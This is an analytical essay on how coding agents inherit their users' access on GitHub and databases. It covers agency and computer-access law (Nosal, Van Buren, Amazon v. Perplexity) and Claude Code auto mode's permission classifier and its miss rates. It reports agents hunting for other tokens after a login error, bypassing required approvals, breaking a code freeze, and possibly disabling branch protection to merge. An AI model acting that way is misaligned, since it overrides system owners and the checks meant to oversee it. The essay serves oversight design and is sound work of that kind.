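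| Admin | All of these | Changing rules that the organisation sets for all its repositories |

(A further role, triage, is for people who sort problem reports without changing code.)

If an agent comes as a GitHub app, an owner of the organisation can install it on any repository. A repository's admin can usually install it on that repository, as long as the app doesn't ask for wider permissions. When other members try to install it, GitHub sends the owners a request.

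A personal access token, which a user creates in her own settings, can avoid that step. GitHub has two kinds. A fine-grained token covers chosen repositories and operations, and an organisation can require an owner to approve each one. A classic token has a few broad scopes and works in every repository its user can access. An organisation can block classic tokens, but it cannot review them individually. Unless it blocks them, a programmer who would need approval to install an agent as an app can run the same agent with a classic token without approval. The retailer's analyst got around the database's grant option in the same way.

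Branch protection limits what any of these people and programs can do to an important branch. An admin can require that every change to `main` arrive as a pull request, pass automated tests and get one or more approvals. Protection also stops anyone from deleting the branch or overwriting its history, unless an admin allows it. Only approvals from people with at least the write role count, and GitHub doesn't let a pull request's author approve it.

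That last rule assumes that the author is a person. If a developer assigns a task to an agent with its own account, the agent is the author, so she can approve its work. GitHub then records two accounts, although only one person was involved. She is also a poor choice as the only reviewer because she wrote the instructions, and if they were wrong, work that follows them will look right to her. When GitHub launched its own coding agent in 2025, it did not let the developer who had requested a pull request approve it. A company that uses other agents needs a similar rule. Recorded delegation makes such a rule possible, since the reviewing system needs a record of whom the agent was working for as well as which account opened the pull request.

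### What one collaborator's token opens

Suppose the retailer keeps the code for its website in a private repository on GitHub and hires a contractor to fix a fault on the checkout page. An admin gives her the write role, and nobody mentions agents. She creates a classic personal access token that covers private repositories, pastes it into a coding agent, describes the fault and leaves the agent running overnight. The `main` branch requires one approval before a pull request can be merged.

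The retailer has agreed that the contractor may fix the checkout page. With her token, the agent can also:

- copy the retailer's entire private code, including its history, to the agent provider's servers;
- overwrite or delete any unprotected branch, including one that holds a colleague's unfinished work;
- approve a colleague's pull request in her name, and merge it if that was the only approval missing;
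- publish a release, which other systems may install automatically;
- obtain passwords and keys that the repository's automated tests use, by editing a script that the tests run;
- close problem reports and write comments as her;
- do much of this in every other repository she can write to, including those of her other clients.

The agent cannot delete the repository, add people to it or change its protection rules, because the contractor can't do those things either. Less obviously, the agent may be able to reach the retailer's passwords through the repository's automated jobs. A classic token needs an additional scope to edit the files that define those jobs, but not to edit the ordinary scripts they run. The retailer can require separate approval for access to its most important keys, but it has to set this up.

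A fine-grained token would have confined the agent to the retailer's repository, but not to the checkout page. On GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also covers reviewing them. The contractor would have needed an unusually careful list of permissions, and the retailer would have needed to require one.

An agent's access to other repositories risks disclosing private information even when every agent behaves as its user intended. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salaries because she can, and it may include them in an answer that everyone in the channel sees. The contractor's agent could do the same with code if it solved the retailer's problem using something it read in another client's private repository. The contractor is entitled to read both clients' code,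 but neither client has agreed to share its code with the other.

Her legal position, including whether she broke her contract, is a separate matter. The retailer could have prevented most of this by refusing classic tokens and giving the agent its own account. Someone at the retailer would then have had to consider the contractor's request before the agent started.

### Two people before the change

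Organizations usually guard against one person's mistake by requiring two people to agree to a change. One proposes it, and the system blocks it until another person with comparable rights approves. The contractor's agent can prepare a fix overnight and open a pull request, but the fix stays out of `main` until a colleague reads and approves it in the morning. Companies use the same method for changes to live systems and for large payments.

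The approval has to apply to exactly what the second person saw. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a three-line fix and then add a fourth line. GitHub can cancel an approval when somebody pushes new code, but an admin has to switch that on. The agent could also push a change to a colleague's open pull request and then approve that pull request in the contractor's name. The ordinary check would pass because the author and the approver are different people, even though no person had seen the agent's change. Another setting prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than whoever pushed last.

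Even a careful second reader sees only the code. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the code it produces. The colleague might approve a fix to the checkout page without knowing that the agent had also deleted another branch. If the retailer wants a second person to approve deletions, it has to require that approval when the agent tries to delete something.

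A refusal has a similarly narrow effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means "when an agent can find another way". A person generally understands that a colleague's objection to a change also applies to other ways of achieving the same result, but an agent may treat the rejection as one failed attempt and look for another route. The rule therefore has to cover those other routes as well as the original request.

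One route is an exemption for admins. By default, GitHub's branch protection doesn't bind a repository's admins, so that somebody can repair a broken website when no colleague is awake. A company that keeps this default relies on its admins to use the exemption rarely. If the head of engineering runs an agent under her own token, the agent inherits the exemption but may not share her reluctance to use it. The agent can bypass the protection without looking for a way around it, because GitHub accepts its push straight to `main` and reports the bypass afterwards. According to the *Financial Times*, Kiro likewise made its change without the second approval that AWS normally required.

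The retailer can apply the rule to admins too, and keep a separate emergency account that no agent can use. This helps against an agent that pushes to `main` without considering the rule. But an admin can also change the rule, and a classic token with the scope for private repositories is enough to do so. An agent that can't merge its work might turn the rule off, merge, and turn it back on. To prevent that, the retailer has to set the rule for the whole organisation, where a repository's admin can't change it, or run the agent under an account with only the write role.

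## What the law says about passing on access

The retailer never told its contractor whether she could run an AI agent on its code. Two bodies of law bear on whshe was entitled to do so. Agency law governs what one person may do on behalf of another, including when that person may delegate the work. Computer-access law makes it an offence to enter someone else's system without permission. The two laws apply different tests, so a user can break her employer's rules without committing an offence.

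### Acting on someone else's behalf

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Calling that person a representative avoids confusion with AI agents. The retailer is a principal, and its analyst is one of its representatives. American courts often look to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the case law. The institute is a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers.

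Under the Restatement, a representative has actual authority to act if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants her to. Her authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. If the retailer asks the analyst to clean up the orders table, she can run queries on it without asking about each one.

Whether she may have an AI agent do the cleaning depends on what the retailer has led her to believe. If the retailer bought the agent for its analysts and her manager has watched her use it, she has good reason to think the retailer approves. Her login is much weaker evidence of approval, since the retailer gave it to her for her own work. Her belief also has to be reasonable, so feeling sure that management would be grateful isn't enough.

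Apparent authority arises when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Despite its name, it is a power to bind the principal, not a right to do so. The manager whose signature bound her company against the board's orders had apparent authority.

Suppose one of the retailer's buyers has ordered lamps from the same supplier for years. She lets an AI agent answer her email, and it orders 5,000 lamps by mistake. The retailer has banned AI agents, but the supplier doesn't know that, and the retailer has always had it deal with this buyer. The retailer would probably have to honour the order, and could hold the buyer responsible for breaking its rules. The retailer could not avoid the contract just because software placed the order, since US legislation on electronic contracts allows software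 to make a contract that no person has reviewed.

Apparent authority would not help the analyst whose AI agent deletes the orders table. No outsider relied on anything, and whether she was allowed to do it is between her and the retailer. The PocketOS case is less clear, because Railway is a separate company. Railway could argue that by creating a key that allows deletions, a customer gives it reason to treat a deletion request made with that key as the customer's own. The contract between the two companies would probably settle the question first.

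A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the analyst's manager learns that an AI agent merged the duplicate orders and decides to keep the result, the retailer has in effect authorised the merge. Ratification requires knowledge of the important facts, so a manager who praises the tidy table without knowing how the analyst produced it has generally not ratified the merge.

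### When a delegate may delegate

Under an old maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate, because a principal who picks someone for her judgment has not agreed to rely on a stranger's. The Restatement keeps this idea as a condition, allowing a representative to appoint a subagent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so. A subagent takes over some of the representative's work for the principal, and the representative is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

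The maxim has long had exceptions. Under the previous Restatement, from 1958, a representative could delegate incidental acts that were "mechanical and ministerial", but not acts that required discretion or the representative's special skill. For example, a lawyer can send a clerk to file papers without asking the client, but can't have the clerk decide whether to settle.

The custom of a trade, the nature of the job or the principal's conduct can also imply consent. In the English case *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner engaged a firm in China to sell a ship for at least $90,000. With his agreement, the firm passed the job to a merchant in Japan, who bought the ship himself and resold it at a large profit. Because the owner had consented to the delegation, the Court of Appeal treated the merchant as the owner's own representative and made him hand over the profit.

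Removing duplicates is only partly mechanical. Deleting one of two rows with the same order number takes no judgment, but if two orders for the same lamp arrive four minutes apart, somebody has to decide whether the customer clicked twice or wanted a pair. An instruction as loose as "remove the duplicates" leaves that decision to the AI agent. A routine task can also start to require judgment partway through, as the one PocketOS gave its AI agent did when the credentials failed to match.

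The maxim does not strictly apply here, because only a person can be a subagent, and in law that includes a company but not an AI agent. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so using an AI agent is legally closer to using a tool than to hiring an assistant. Zefang Wu (2026) relies on this passage in arguing about AI agents in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*.

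That makes the starting point easier for the analyst, because employees routinely choose tools such as spreadsheet macros without needing authority to appoint anyone. But she still has to follow the retailer's lawful instructions, take reasonable care and protect its confidential information. If the retailer has banned AI agents, she can't get around the ban by arguing that she appointed no one. Even without a ban, leaving an agent running overnight on the retailer's systems can be careless.

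It also leaves her less room to shift the blame. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for a worker who abandons the job to pursue his own ends, because the worker is a separate person. The analyst can't say that of software. Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

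The merchant in Japan owed duties directly to the shipowner. An AI agent owes the retailer no duties, but the company behind it can owe them, and Wu argues that this company, not the code, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. It is doubtful, though, that the company is the retailer's subagent. A firm that sells the analyst a subscription has usually agreed to provide a service on its own terms, and may not know that the retailer exists. The retailer may therefore have no contract with the company that received its customers' addresses.

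### Borrowed passwords and the hacking statute

The main US law on entering computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. In the statute, accessing a system means entering it. Violations can lead to criminal prosecution or a private lawsuit, although a private claim like Amazon's against Perplexity also requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

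Some judges used agency law to decide what "authorization" meant. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an employee who was about to leave a property business wiped his company laptop with a secure-erasure program. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, reasoned that his disloyalty had ended the agency relationship and, with it, his authority to use the laptop. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, disagreed three years later in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka*, reasoning that an employee has authorization until the employer withdraws it, even if he is already working against the employer.

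The Ninth Circuit then had to decide whether an employee could pass on her authorisation. David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry in 2004 to start a rival, and several colleagues joined him. Korn/Ferry cancelled their logins. Nosal's former assistant stayed at the firm, and the colleagues who had left used her login to take information from its database of executives. A jury convicted Nosal, and in *United States v. Nosal* (2016) the court upheld the CFAA convictions by two votes to one.

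The majority held that permission had to come from Korn/Ferry. In terms of the retailer's four questions, the assistant could use the database and was allowed to for her work, but she had no right to let in Nosal's group, whose access the firm had revoked. Otherwise, any employee could override the company's decision by sharing a password.

Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he thought the case was about sharing passwords, which millions of people do. His examples, both against the system owner's rules, were a husband who logs in to his wife's bank account to pay a bill and an office worker who has a friend open his email to print a boarding pass. He argued that if only the owner's permission counts, the majority had given no workable reason why these people were not criminals too. He would have required prosecutors to show that the person logging in had permission from neither the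 owner nor a legitimate account holder.

The majority answered that Korn/Ferry had expressly revoked the access of Nosal's group, which was not true of the husband. The difference is real, but it limits what the case can settle about AI agents, because a retailer that has never mentioned them has not told anyone to stay out, as Korn/Ferry had told particular people.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit also decided in 2016, involved an owner who objected. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first hundred people who brought it a hundred new friends, and with users' consent it sent invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

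The court did not think Power Ventures had broken the law from the start, because it could reasonably have taken its users' consent as permission. After the letter, though, it "needed authorization both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook. The judges compared it to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank throws him out, his friend's permission to open the box doesn't entitle him to come back in.

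So the users' consent had some legal effect, but it was not enough once the owner had refused access. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The access violated it in this case because of the letter and the block.

### Entitled to enter

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who took money in an FBI sting to run a licence-plate search with his own login. His department allowed him to use the database only for police work. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorised access, which the statute defines as using permitted access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain".

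The case depended largely on the word "so". The government took it to mean "in those circumstances", which meant that an officer entitled to a record for police work was not entitled to it for a bribe. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the word referred back to the use of a computer that one may access. On that reading, a person exceeds authorised access only by getting into files, folders or databases that are off-limits to him. Van Buren could get licence-plate records from that database, so his corrupt purpose did not make the search a CFAA offence.

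The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It warned that if an improper purpose could bring the gate down, the law would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer against company policy. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that permission ordinarily comes with conditions. He gave the example of a valet, who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

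Justice Thomas's example of a valet, who may park a car but not take it for a joyride, is a better guide to authority than the majority's test of whether the gates to a system are up or down. No justice suggested that Van Buren was allowed to sell database searches; the majority only refused to make every broken rule a federal crime. The Court also left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can be a contract or policy, such as an employer's ban on AI agents.

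Lower courts have since been reluctant to treat workplace rules as gates. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), an employee at home with Covid had a colleague log in to her office computer with her password and send her a spreadsheet of passwords. This broke the company's rules, but the Third Circuit declined to apply the CFAA, partly because employers have other remedies, such as suing for breach of contract. Both women still worked at the company, unlike Nosal's group. Their case is probably the closest of these to the analyst's, in which an AI agent takes the colleague's place.

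A rule about the method of access may carry even less legal weight. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), Rimini, a support company, had downloaded Oracle's files for Oracle's own licensees using automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit found no violation of California's computer-access law, because Rimini was allowed to take the files and had only used a forbidden method. Wu cites this case to argue that a platform that objects to AI agents is likewise objecting to the user's method.

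### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents had to choose between these precedents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. The user logs in to her Amazon account and tells the Assistant what she wants.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon tried to block Comet when it came out, but the block worked only at first. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the AI agent, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from its user. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer complained in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently".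 Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures*, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. She accepted that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission. But Amazon had refused permission, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she did not think the users' permission could make up for that.

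The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The court heard the appeal in June. According to a news report reposted by the investment website Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested a comparison in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

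Two months later the judges dropped the image of the key. On 4 August, Tung, Hinderaker and Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, set the injunction aside. They began with the route that information takes:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for the next step.
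4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges held that Perplexity had not itself entered Amazon's computers. They also held that it had not entered them through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," Smith wrote, and the user was the one using it to enter Amazon.

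The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They also worried that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, a customer who asked it to buy shampoo might be guilty of helping, and they doubted that Congress had meant that. California's law defines access more broadly, but Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the claim under it failed for the same reason, because it also depends on who gains access or causes it.

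SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court lifted the injunction partly because it found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the Assistant might choose a worse product or price, but the judges thought that customers who had decided to use the Assistant would blame it.

### Whose authorisation counts is still open

The panel decided who enters Amazon's computers, but not whose permission that person needs. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that because the judges found no access by Perplexity, they did not need to consider whether it lacked authorisation. *Power Ventures* therefore still stands. Smith noted that the court in that case had assumed that Power Ventures entered Facebook's computers and had spent most of its analysis on authorisation. He also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime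 governing agentic AI."

The court found only that Amazon had sued the wrong party under this statute. It did not rule that a user's permission overrides the platform's, which would have required finding that Perplexity accessed Amazon's systems but that the customer's consent was enough. The finding is also provisional, because the appeal concerned Amazon's likely success on the evidence so far.

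If the customer is the one who enters, the next question is whether she is authorised. In a comment on McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. The judges wanted to protect users from criminal liability, but their reasoning makes the user the only person whose entry could be unlawful. *Van Buren* probably protects her in practice, since her password works and the account is hers. Her contract with Amazon is a separate question, because the judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

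The result also depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Many AI agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, run on the provider's computers and contact websites from there. The judges expressly left open whether a company with more control over its AI agent might count as accessing a site itself. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's. That may be prudent, but it would let a provider change its legal position by rerouting the same clicks through the user's laptop, which would make little difference to a retailer whose orders had disappeared.

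Wu proposes that when an AI agent does what its user asked, its provider should be presumed to have the user's authorisation, wherever the provider's servers are. The presumption would fail if the provider used the session for its own ends, for instance to collect data for another product. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Wu builds on, describes a similar test for shared passwords in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), under which someone with a borrowed password is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent. The husband paying his wife's bill would pass that test, but Nosal's group would fail it if they used the assistant's login for their own new business.

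This test explains more of the cases than the location of a server does. Its practical weakness is that a website can't see the user's instructions, as Wu concedes, so it might need a lawsuit to find out whom the agent was acting for. The test also assumes that the account holder had authorisation to share. That is plausible for a shopper, whose account exists so she can buy things for herself. But an employee's account exists for her employer's purposes, and an AI agent can follow her instructions faithfully while doing something the employer never agreed to.

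Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. It argued that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against what AI agents might do in their systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, now accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The judges confined their conclusion to the record before them, so it could change if they had the facts about the servers wrong.

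Amazon has also started relying more on its contract with customers. The day before, it had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a pop-up that cites the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. The pop-up is aimed at the customer, who is the one bound by the contract. If Amazon's terms forbid AI agents, she may have promised not to let one use her account, even though she owns it. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed any customer's account for using the Assistant. Amazon also offers its own AI agent that buys from other shops.

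### An employee's AI agent on an employer's system

None of these courts considered a case in which an employee's AI agent worked on her employer's system, so we can only infer how their rulings apply to the retailer's analyst. The table gives the most likely results in the Ninth Circuit.

| Situation | Who probably enters the system | Likely position under the CFAA | Position towards the retailer |
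|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent works in her session, and the retailer has said nothing about AI agents | The analyst | No violation | Depends on what she could reasonably believe it wanted |
| The same, but the retailer has banned AI agents | The analyst | Probably no violation | She has disobeyed an instruction |
| Provider's servers log in as her after the retailer has told the provider to stop | Possibly the provider | The provider may be liable, as Power Ventures was | She had no right to override the refusal |
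| A former employee runs an AI agent with her login | The former employee | Probably a violation, as in *Nosal* | She had no right to lend the login |
| AI agent finds a colleague's key and opens payroll records closed to her | Probably the analyst | Unclear, because she may not have intended it | She had no authority to open them |

In the first two situations, the August ruling treats the AI agent as her tool, so the question is whether she herself had permission to enter. She has a working login to the orders table, so under *Van Buren* the gate is up. The retailer could argue that its ban lowered the gate, a possibility the Supreme Court left open, but *Durenleau*, *Rimini* and the rule of lenity make that argument difficult. Even if she committed no offence, she was not necessarily allowed to use the AI agent, and the retailer could still discipline her or perhaps sue her for the loss.

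The third situation may become common, because so many AI agents run on their providers' servers. For access before the retailer objects, the provider could argue that it reasonably relied on a user's consent, as Power Ventures successfully argued about its early invitations. The provider's case would be weaker, because Facebook's users controlled their own pages and data, while the analyst controls none of the customer records. The Vercel employee who connected an outside AI tool to a company account was in much the same position as the analyst. A retailer that wants to rely on *Power Ventures* should object in writing to the provider as well as to its own staff.

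The last situation is the hardest. The analyst wasn't allowed into the payroll, and her AI agent got in with somebody else's key, much as the one at PocketOS used a token it had found. Treating the agent as her tool makes the entry hers, but the CFAA requires that she entered intentionally. She meant to remove duplicate orders and was asleep at the time. Hinderaker's question about intent has no answer here, because the analyst was the only party capable of intent and she didn't know the agent had entered the payroll. A prosecutor would have a better case if the same thing had happened the week before and she had started the agent again anyway.

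English law comes closer to making the owner's consent the test. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access to data is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control that kind of access and do not have consent from someone who is. In *R v Bow Street Magistrates' Court, ex parte Allison* (1999), the House of Lords applied this to an American Express employee in Florida. She could open any customer's account on her computer, but the company had authorised her to open only those it assigned to her. She opened others and passed on details that accomplices used to forge cards. The Lords held that her access to the other accounts was unauthorised.

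Suppose the retailer's analyst may look only at orders from the north of England, though the database shows her the whole country's. If she opened the southern orders, an American court following *Van Buren* would probably treat her access as authorised, while an English court following *Allison* could find it unauthorised. A ban on AI agents is less certain to make access unauthorised in English law, because the Lords took the "kind" of access to mean actions such as viewing or altering data, which a person and an AI agent can both do. The basic English offence also requires her to know that the access is unauthorised. If her AI agent strays into the southern orders overnight, she probably has a defence in either country for the first night.

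## What the agent does when its user lacks the authority

While the analyst sleeps, only the agent can notice that it has opened orders she isn't allowed to see. A human assistant might see that the rows belonged to another region and leave them alone. Developers try to get similar restraint from agents by training the model to hold back and by running a second program that checks its actions before they happen. Either method can stop an agent from going beyond its instructions, but it is harder to stop an agent whose user had no right to give those instructions, because most of what the agent knows about permission comes from that user.

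### What developers tell their models

Suppose the retailer's contractor tells her coding agent to delete a branch called `checkout-redesign`, which she thinks is an abandoned experiment. Two of the retailer's developers have been adding to it all month. Nobody has protected the branch, so her write role lets her delete it. But the retailer hired her to fix a bug on the checkout page, and that job doesn't give her the authority to delete other people's work.

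Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and guides their training. Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, operators (mostly businesses that build products on the model) and users. It should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes keeping to what it has been "asked and authorized to do" and not harming third parties on a principal's behalf. The constitution also calls for special caution before destructive actions, when waiting for a person to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay. An agent that followed this advice would check the branch, see the recent commits (saved changes, each with its author's name) and tell the contractor about them before deleting anything.

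OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that runs from OpenAI through developers to users. For long tasks with little supervision, it requires a "scope of autonomy", an agreement about which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The contractor explicitly asked for the deletion, but the loss of her colleagues' work is a side effect she probably doesn't know about, so the agent should check with her under the Model Spec too.

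In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its in-house models. It bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). The most relevant rule for the branch is that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). If the retailer had protected the branch, a model following the code would report that GitHub had refused the deletion, and stop. Without that protection, the model could delete the branch without working around anything, so this rule would give it no reason to hesitate. Microsoft put the draft out for public consultation and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so nobody can yet test how well its models follow it.

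All this helps if the contractor has made a mistake and is glad to hear about it. If she replies, "I know, delete it anyway", the three documents offer much less help. Anthropic and OpenAI rank only the people who built or configured the agent above its user. The retailer owns the repository, but unless it also set up the agent, it is a third party. The agent should avoid harming it, but has no instructions from it to follow. Microsoft's emphasis on human control doesn't settle the matter either, because the contractor is a human in control of the agent.

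The agent might still refuse because the deletion would harm the two developers. But they probably have copies of the branch on their own computers, so the harm may look small, and the contractor may well have a good reason that she hasn't given.

If the retailer supplied the agent, it could add a rule to the agent's standing instructions that nobody may delete a branch somebody else is using. That rule would normally outrank the contractor's instructions. It would have no effect on an agent she pays for herself and runs on her own laptop.

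The constitution's closest guidance on borrowed authority is its advice on teams of agents. If one agent passes on an approval that it lacked the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself. The same applies when the contractor says, "The team said it's fine." But an agent that demanded proof every time someone relayed an approval would be of little use in an office, where people settle most things by talking.

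### What an automatic permission check reads

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. In auto mode, a second model handles most of these approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and scheduled the same change for most of its other Claude apps in late October.

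Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them in the version history.
3. Everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier. This includes typed commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

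The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same evidence again and reasons before deciding. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes whatever the agent has read in files or on web pages, because attackers can hide instructions there. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

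More than twenty rules describe what the classifier should block by default. They cover destroying data, sending it to outsiders, switching off logs, pushing straight to `main`, changing shared resources that the agent did not create, and searching for credentials. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began looking through configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. The classifier would now block that search.

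A blocked action can still go ahead if the user has authorised it, but the classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In another case from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete every one whose name matched a pattern. The classifier would stop this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. It would also stop an agent that was told to "cancel my job" and chose the job with the most similar name, which might belong to someone else.

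The check relies on a boundary around what it treats as the user's own. By default, the boundary includes only the repository she is working in, but she can add her company's other repositories, storage and internal services. It is mainly meant to stop data leaks and doesn't reflect who has rights over what is inside it. The retailer's repository therefore becomes trusted as soon as the contractor starts working in it, although she owns none of it.

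Her order to delete `checkout-redesign` would therefore probably pass. She named the branch, which is the specific consent the classifier checks for. The classifier doesn't receive the evidence against her, the list of other people's commits, because that list reached the agent as command output. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions some extra context that the classifier had by August, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Neither would show whether the contractor had the right to delete the branch. The check is better suited to an agent like Replit's, which broke a freeze that its user had announced in his own messages.

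A company can add what Anthropic calls hard denies, which are actions the classifier never approves, even at a user's request. A system owner can use these to add its own limits to the check, at least for people whose settings it manages.

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without getting around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to check with its user. If it has no way to reach the user, the program shuts down. The analyst might wake up to find that her agent stopped at midnight with most of the duplicates still there, which is annoying but far better than a missing table.

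### How often the check is wrong

Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) describes the stress test that produced the 81% rate. The testers placed things the user had authorised next to similar things she had not.

| Test | What the check faced | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
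| Anthropic, real staff sessions | 52 overeager actions; 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Anthropic, comparison with people | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not tested |
| Anthropic, attacks by Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the check | 7% | Not given |
| besthub.dev, stress test | 253 actions with unclear limits | 81% | 19.8% |

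The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. The classifier misjudged how far these users' consent went even though they were talking to their own agents about their own tasks. A contract between the retailer and its contractor would be harder to interpret, even if the classifier had access to it.

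In the stress test, 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised got through, or 81%. The published figures imply that 51 of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode automatically allows actions of their kind. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 that did reach it, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions that it judged. The testers used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has strengthened the check since it launched auto mode. The testers also chose cases near the boundary of what the user had authorised. Such cases are rarer in ordinary work, but they matter on a shared system, where a user may be allowed to delete one branch but not another.

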